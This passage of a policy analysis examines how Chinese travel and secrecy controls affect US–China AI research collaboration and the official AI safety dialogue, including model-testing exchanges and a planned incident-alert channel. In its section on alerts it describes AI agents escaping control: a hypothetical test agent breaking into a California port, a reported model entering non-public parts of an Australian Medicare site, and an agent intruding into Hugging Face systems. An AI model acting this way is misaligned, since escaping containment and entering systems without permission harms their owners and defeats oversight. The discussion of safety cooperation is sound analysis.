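An American rule started this dispute, but Chinese pressure not to attend has outlasted it. The pressure isn't a security control in the legal sense, since no statute forbids researchers to go and no officer holds their passports, but it may have much the same effect on a young researcher who needs a promotion. Because of this pressure, a low Chinese turnout at the conference, due to take place in Sydney in December 2026, would be nearly useless as evidence about travel approvals.

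### Comparing China's partners

One could separate the causes by comparing China's contact with several countries before and after each measure. American visa rules should mainly reduce contact with the United States, while most Chinese controls should reduce contact with all countries. The table shows the pattern expected from each cause alone.

| Cause | Contact with the US | Contact with Britain | Contact with Singapore |
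|---|---|---|---|
| US visa refusals and the China Initiative | Falls | Steady, or rises as scientists go there instead | Steady, or rises for the same reason |
| Revised Counter-Espionage Law, July 2023 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Reported advice against travel to the US and its allies, February 2025 | Falls | Falls | Steady |
| Reported travel approvals, May 2026 | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Estimating the effect of China's 2023 law on joint AI papers requires a comparison with a pair of countries that doesn't include China. Suppose that, after the law, China's joint papers with the United States fell by 20% and those with Singapore by 5%. The 15-point difference measures whatever affected only the American relationship, because the law affected both relationships and its effect cancels out. If joint papers by Singapore and South Korea rose by 5% over the same period, China's papers with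 Singapore were about 10 points lower than expected, and Chinese controls might be the reason.

Other changes inside China, such as the growth of domestic research, could also explain those 10 points. The travel approvals offer a way to test the effect of the controls separately, because press reports say they apply to selected staff at private firms. If company researchers stopped travelling to Singapore after May 2026 while professors in the same field kept going, the growth of domestic research would be a poor explanation for the difference.

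No published study appears to make this comparison for the Chinese measures. Flynn and colleagues use a related method, but they measure the effects of overall tension between the two countries, and the first version of their paper appeared less than a year after the revised law took effect. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* has suitable data on many countries, but it covers AI papers only through 2021.

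The partial evidence is mixed. A analysis by the data company Clarivate found China's research cooperation with Europe deepening and its ties with Southeast Asia expanding, according to CGTN (2025), as one would expect if American policy were the main cause. But the analysis covers all of science over 25 years, and CGTN, as a state broadcaster, had an incentive to publicise it. The Strategist, looking only at critical technologies, reports a divide between China and America's allies as well as between China and America. Allied governments have adopted their own restrictions, so the divide does not prove that Chinese controls are responsible.

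Europe is an imperfect comparison because of its own policies and because the China Initiative also affected collaboration across other Western countries, according to a 2025 study by Geng, Wu and Chen cited in the *PLOS ONE* paper. Singapore is probably a better choice. *The Impact of International Collaborations with Highly Publishing Countries in Computer Science* (2025) ranks it fourth among China's partners outside the European Union and the United States, so there should be enough papers to count. However, scientists who cannot get an American visa may go to Singapore instead, which would hide some of the damage done by Chinese controls.

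Papers also take months or years to appear, so the approvals reported in May 2026 will hardly show in publication data before 2027. Speaker lists from AI conferences in Singapore would show a change sooner, if somebody recorded each speaker's employer and whether they came in person.

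## How the controls bear on official US–China AI talks

Officials travel under different rules from company staff, so one could learn little about government talks from a speaker list in Singapore. American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their next official AI talks were in September 2026, five days after Order No. 841 took effect, so the new exit rules did not prevent them. The controls may still affect what Chinese officials know about their country's models and how much they can tell the Americans.

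### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Accounts of the Geneva meeting agree that diplomats spoke for China but disagree about how much technical expertise the Americans brought. Singer (2026) writes in the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes technical expertise as "sorely lacking" in Geneva, but it names only the leaders of each side. A National Security Council official and a State Department envoy led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. American specialists may have attended under generalist leaders, in which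 case both accounts are partly right.

Concordia AI credits the Geneva talks with one result, an agreement later that year between Biden and Xi that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The channel lapsed after the Biden administration left office. The Asia Society says it lapsed because the people who ran it did not come from institutions with technical capacity and authority over advanced models.

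Xi and Trump agreed to restart official AI talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In July the participants and agenda were still undecided, according to a Reuters report relayed by Quartz (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who also writes for the Asia Society, expected the two sides to seek agreement on definitions of basic terms such as "frontier model", according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Private experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had already published a glossary of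 such terms.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng on 20 September. The next day he announced a formal dialogue with an "incident line" and said he wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Trump and Xi endorsed the safety channel at their summit later that week. The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese foreign ministry still called the talks an AI dialogue.

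The fullest public description of the plan is Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November, which the Treasury released as prepared for delivery. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the plan's three items: best practices for testing advanced models before release, human judgment in command of the technology, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. In the passages that The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes, Bessent said only that he expected the exchange on testing, but he presented the alert channel as agreed.

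Chinese accounts give less detail. Xinhua's report on the same speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the dialogue and its purpose of guarding against shared risks, but not testing or alerts. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list those areas of work either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Beijing has confirmed that the dialogue exists, but most of what outsiders know about its content comes from one American official.

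The same imbalance followed the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his statement and Xinhua's account, in which Xi asks for AI to remain under human control and the military is not mentioned. A day after the meeting, the United States had not published its own account, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. These reports do not establish whether working teams from the AI dialogue also met in Shenzhen.

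### What changes when an official travels

Diplomats travel on their superiors' orders, so travel rules limit them less than their superiors' decisions about who joins the delegation, what its members are told before they leave and what they may disclose.

If the Americans ask how often a new Chinese model writes malicious code on request, a Chinese official will probably read from his brief or promise to check at home. A professor could guess and everyone would treat the answer as a guess, but the Americans may take an official's guess as his government's position. The rules on work secrets also cover the official, which gives him good reason not to improvise.

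The official can also lawfully say things that the engineer cannot. The State Secrets Law gave the engineer who warned two colleagues over dinner in Singapore a reason to keep quiet. But before a delegation leaves, it can get approval under that law for what it plans to disclose, so a government that wants to share a test result can have it approved this way.

However, officials can share only what they have been told. If no ministry has asked a company about its model's hacking ability, the delegation won't have that information to share, even if secrecy rules would allow it.

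A ministry could fill that gap by taking an engineer along. If she needed travel approval, the ministry would request it from another part of the government, and she should get it more easily than if she were travelling as a foreign organiser's guest. This is an inference from how the state works, as no public record shows a ministry making such a request or an agency refusing one.

### Who could speak for China about a model

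Even a delegation with good engineers would need someone who could make commitments for the government. The people who know how to test advanced models often have no decision-making power, and the officials who have it cannot test the models. The Asia Society calls this the "expertise-authority gap", and the table draws on its survey of Chinese institutions.

| Chinese body | What it brings to AI talks | Its limits |
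|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Represents China abroad on AI | Lacks technical staff, and the rank to direct other ministries |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade tools | Higher-ranking bodies can take over sensitive cases |
| Cyberspace Administration | Clears generative AI services and requires security assessments | Closely tied to the Party's control of information |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and computing infrastructure | Not mainly a technical agency, and does not focus on model safety |
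| State security and public security ministries | Intelligence, cybercrime and network protection | Less visible to foreign negotiators |
| Armed forces | Knowledge of military uses and risks | Report through a separate channel |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links institutes that test models | Does no testing itself and has no authority to negotiate |

Vice Premier He Lifeng, who met Bessent in September, oversees finance and trade negotiations. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for the national science and technology agenda. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the Cyberspace Administration through a Party commission. An agreement on testing models would need cooperation from offices under all three, which He Lifeng cannot order on his own.

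The foreign ministry relies on outside scholars for technical advice, notably the Tsinghua institute where Xue Lan is dean and Fu Ying is honorary dean. Chinese diplomats have therefore probably learned some of what they know about dangerous models from academics, who may have heard it from companies. If companies become more guarded with academics, the diplomats will learn less too, even though no control has applied to the diplomats themselves.

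The United States has a version of the same gap. Its Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and Bessent has a small staff. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models under voluntary agreements and cannot block a release. An executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for judging which models have dangerous cyber abilities, and officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations in the meantime. If the two sides share little about testing, American secrecy may be as much a reason as Chinese secrecy.

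### Exchanging methods for testing models

Information about testing has to pass from a Chinese laboratory to the Chinese government, and then to the Americans. The best-documented part of this route goes through the Cyberspace Administration. The agency requires security assessments from developers of large foundation models, and its filing system is the main clearance for generative AI services. The government therefore learns something about a model before the public can use it as a service.

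It is less clear how much the Chinese government learns about extreme risks. A framework issued under the administration's guidance in September 2025 covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, but this does not prove that companies hand over results on those subjects. The Asia Society saw no Chinese equivalent to the close work between American government testers and laboratories.

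Beijing can also draw on testing expertise outside the private companies. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations for extreme risks, and Singer reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. A Chinese ministry could send a scientist from the laboratory to explain how the lab tests models, without needing anyone from DeepSeek or Alibaba.

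Inside the government, a company's filing may become a work secret, and the regulator would have to agree to let the negotiators use it. A general lesson, such as "test the model again after connecting it to the internet", should be easy to clear because it reveals no company's results. A statement that a named model passed nine of ten hacking tests would be harder to clear, because it discloses an ability that the company, and perhaps the state, would prefer to keep confidential.

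Singer would set similar limits on what the American side shares. He wants the two sides to discuss how to organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would not have them explain how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge fed into models in fields such as biology. Chinese data and technology export rules place few restrictions on an exchange within those limits. The rules would matter if the Americans asked for test logs, or if the Chinese side offered a tool that finds software flaws and would be restricted under the draft catalogue of October 2026.

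A bigger risk to this exchange is that it will be too general to be useful. The officials have to relay what they learn to the laboratories, and someone who has never run a red team may not recognize which details to record. Singer advises the American government to prepare with its own developers. Chinese officials could do the same in Beijing before they leave, which would spare the engineers from crossing a border but leave them absent when follow-up questions arise.

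### Alerting the other side to an incident

An alert has to move much faster. Suppose an AI agent being tested at a Chinese company escapes on a Friday night and breaks into the computers of a California port. The Americans see an attack from China, and the company doesn't discover until Saturday morning that its own agent was responsible.

Xiao Qian (2026) warns in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a government with little time and little trust may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Xiao suggests that both countries begin by designating emergency contact points in their relevant agencies.

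The company has to tell its government first. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report security incidents, but a company might hesitate to report one whose only known victim is abroad, and it will want to be sure its agent was responsible before admitting anything. It could not safely contact the port directly because of the espionage law and the rules on undisclosed software flaws.

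Once the Cyberspace Administration knows, China's top leaders should hear quickly. The Asia Society expects threat assessments from that system to reach them fast because Cai Qi oversees it. Informing Washington is a separate decision, in which several offices have an interest. State security may want to know what the disclosure would reveal about Chinese hacking tools, the police may want to finish their investigation, and somebody may propose classifying the whole affair. No law forbids the government to send the alert, but a weekend of consultations could delay it enough to do as much harm as a ban.

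The first message can be short. It needs only the time, the systems affected, a statement that the intrusion was accidental and, if possible, a way to stop the agent. The data and technology export rules hardly apply, because the message doesn't need to include model weights, user logs or training methods. The two governments could agree on a form in advance and let a duty officer send it without further review, but it is not known whether they plan to. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a serious incident or what should happen after an alert.

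An incident in Australia shows why the threshold matters. In June 2026, an OpenAI model in an internal exercise accessed non-public parts of the country's Medicare statistics website. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If a Chinese model did the same to an American agency, one official might see a minor fault and another a foreign intrusion. Christopher LaRoche argues in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, cited by EconoTimes, that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for such cases.

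The controls could do the most damage in the conversation after the alert. The Americans will ask how the agent got in, whether copies of it are still running and whether anyone can download the model. Only the engineers who built the agent are likely to know. If every question has to pass through a ministry and every answer needs clearance, the port may stay closed for days. The Chinese government could put an engineer on the line at once if it had decided beforehand to let her speak.

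Some help can cross the border without anyone's permission. Xiao notes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The model was already public, so the defenders did not have to ask Beijing.

### Do the controls starve the talks of experts?

The argument that the controls affect official talks starts with Geneva, where China sent diplomats to what the Americans had intended as a technical discussion. The people with the knowledge that the delegation lacked are mostly in small teams at the leading companies, and according to Bloomberg, the people who now need approval to travel work at those companies. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that opportunities for direct contact between Chinese and American researchers were "increasingly limited". She wanted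 researchers to be able to join technical discussions without fearing that later travel or academic exchange would become harder.

Her complaint carries weight because she organises such meetings and works in Beijing. But she does not say whose rules she means, and she could equally mean American visa refusals or Chinese travel approvals. She proposes meeting online or in third countries. That would help with visas and with the Chinese advice against visiting the United States, but it would do less for an engineer who needs approval for every foreign trip.

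Geneva is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the meeting took place nine months before the first press report of travel advice to AI researchers, and Beijing may simply have chosen delegates suited to discussing export controls. Xiao herself thinks the main obstacles to official cooperation are political rather than technical, and she asked both governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

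### Or do they route contact through the state?

On this view, Beijing wants contact to pass through channels it can supervise, rather than to prevent it, and it can authorise whatever it finds useful. The timing fits this view and suggests that Beijing does not regard all discussion of AI with Americans as dangerous. Bloomberg reported the travel approvals eleven days after Trump's visit to Beijing ended, and the approvals for families eight days after Bessent met He Lifeng. The draft export controls on AI followed in October, and a month later, in Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety.

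Some Chinese scholars also want cooperation on terms that a state would have to negotiate. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming, provided that they are reciprocal. According to Concordia AI, she wrote in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington alone defines. A delegation at official talks can ask for reciprocity, which an engineer at a workshop cannot guarantee.

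However, different ministries may have tightened travel controls and arranged talks without consulting each other, so the timing does not prove a plan. The Asia Society describes overlapping mandates, which make this quite likely. Those overlaps also weaken the claim that the state can authorise what it wants. The Cyberspace Administration can approve a data transfer and the Ministry of Commerce a technology export, while state security can object to the person who would explain the data or technology. An exchange that needs several approvals can fail because one office is slow, even if Xi has endorsed the dialogue.

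There is stronger evidence that Beijing permits official talks than that it sends experts to them. China has held the talks, and its leader has publicly praised their purpose, but there is no public record of a frontier-lab engineer taking part in any of them. Agencies may have kept the engineers away, ministries may not have invited them, or the talks may not yet have reached questions that need them.

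The membership of the next delegations would help distinguish between these. The Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute on AI safety under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His presence would suggest that Beijing wants technical knowledge at the talks, though he could not report on unreleased models at DeepSeek unless the company had told him about them. A named engineer from a company whose staff reportedly need travel approval would be much stronger evidence, especially at a meeting outside China. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
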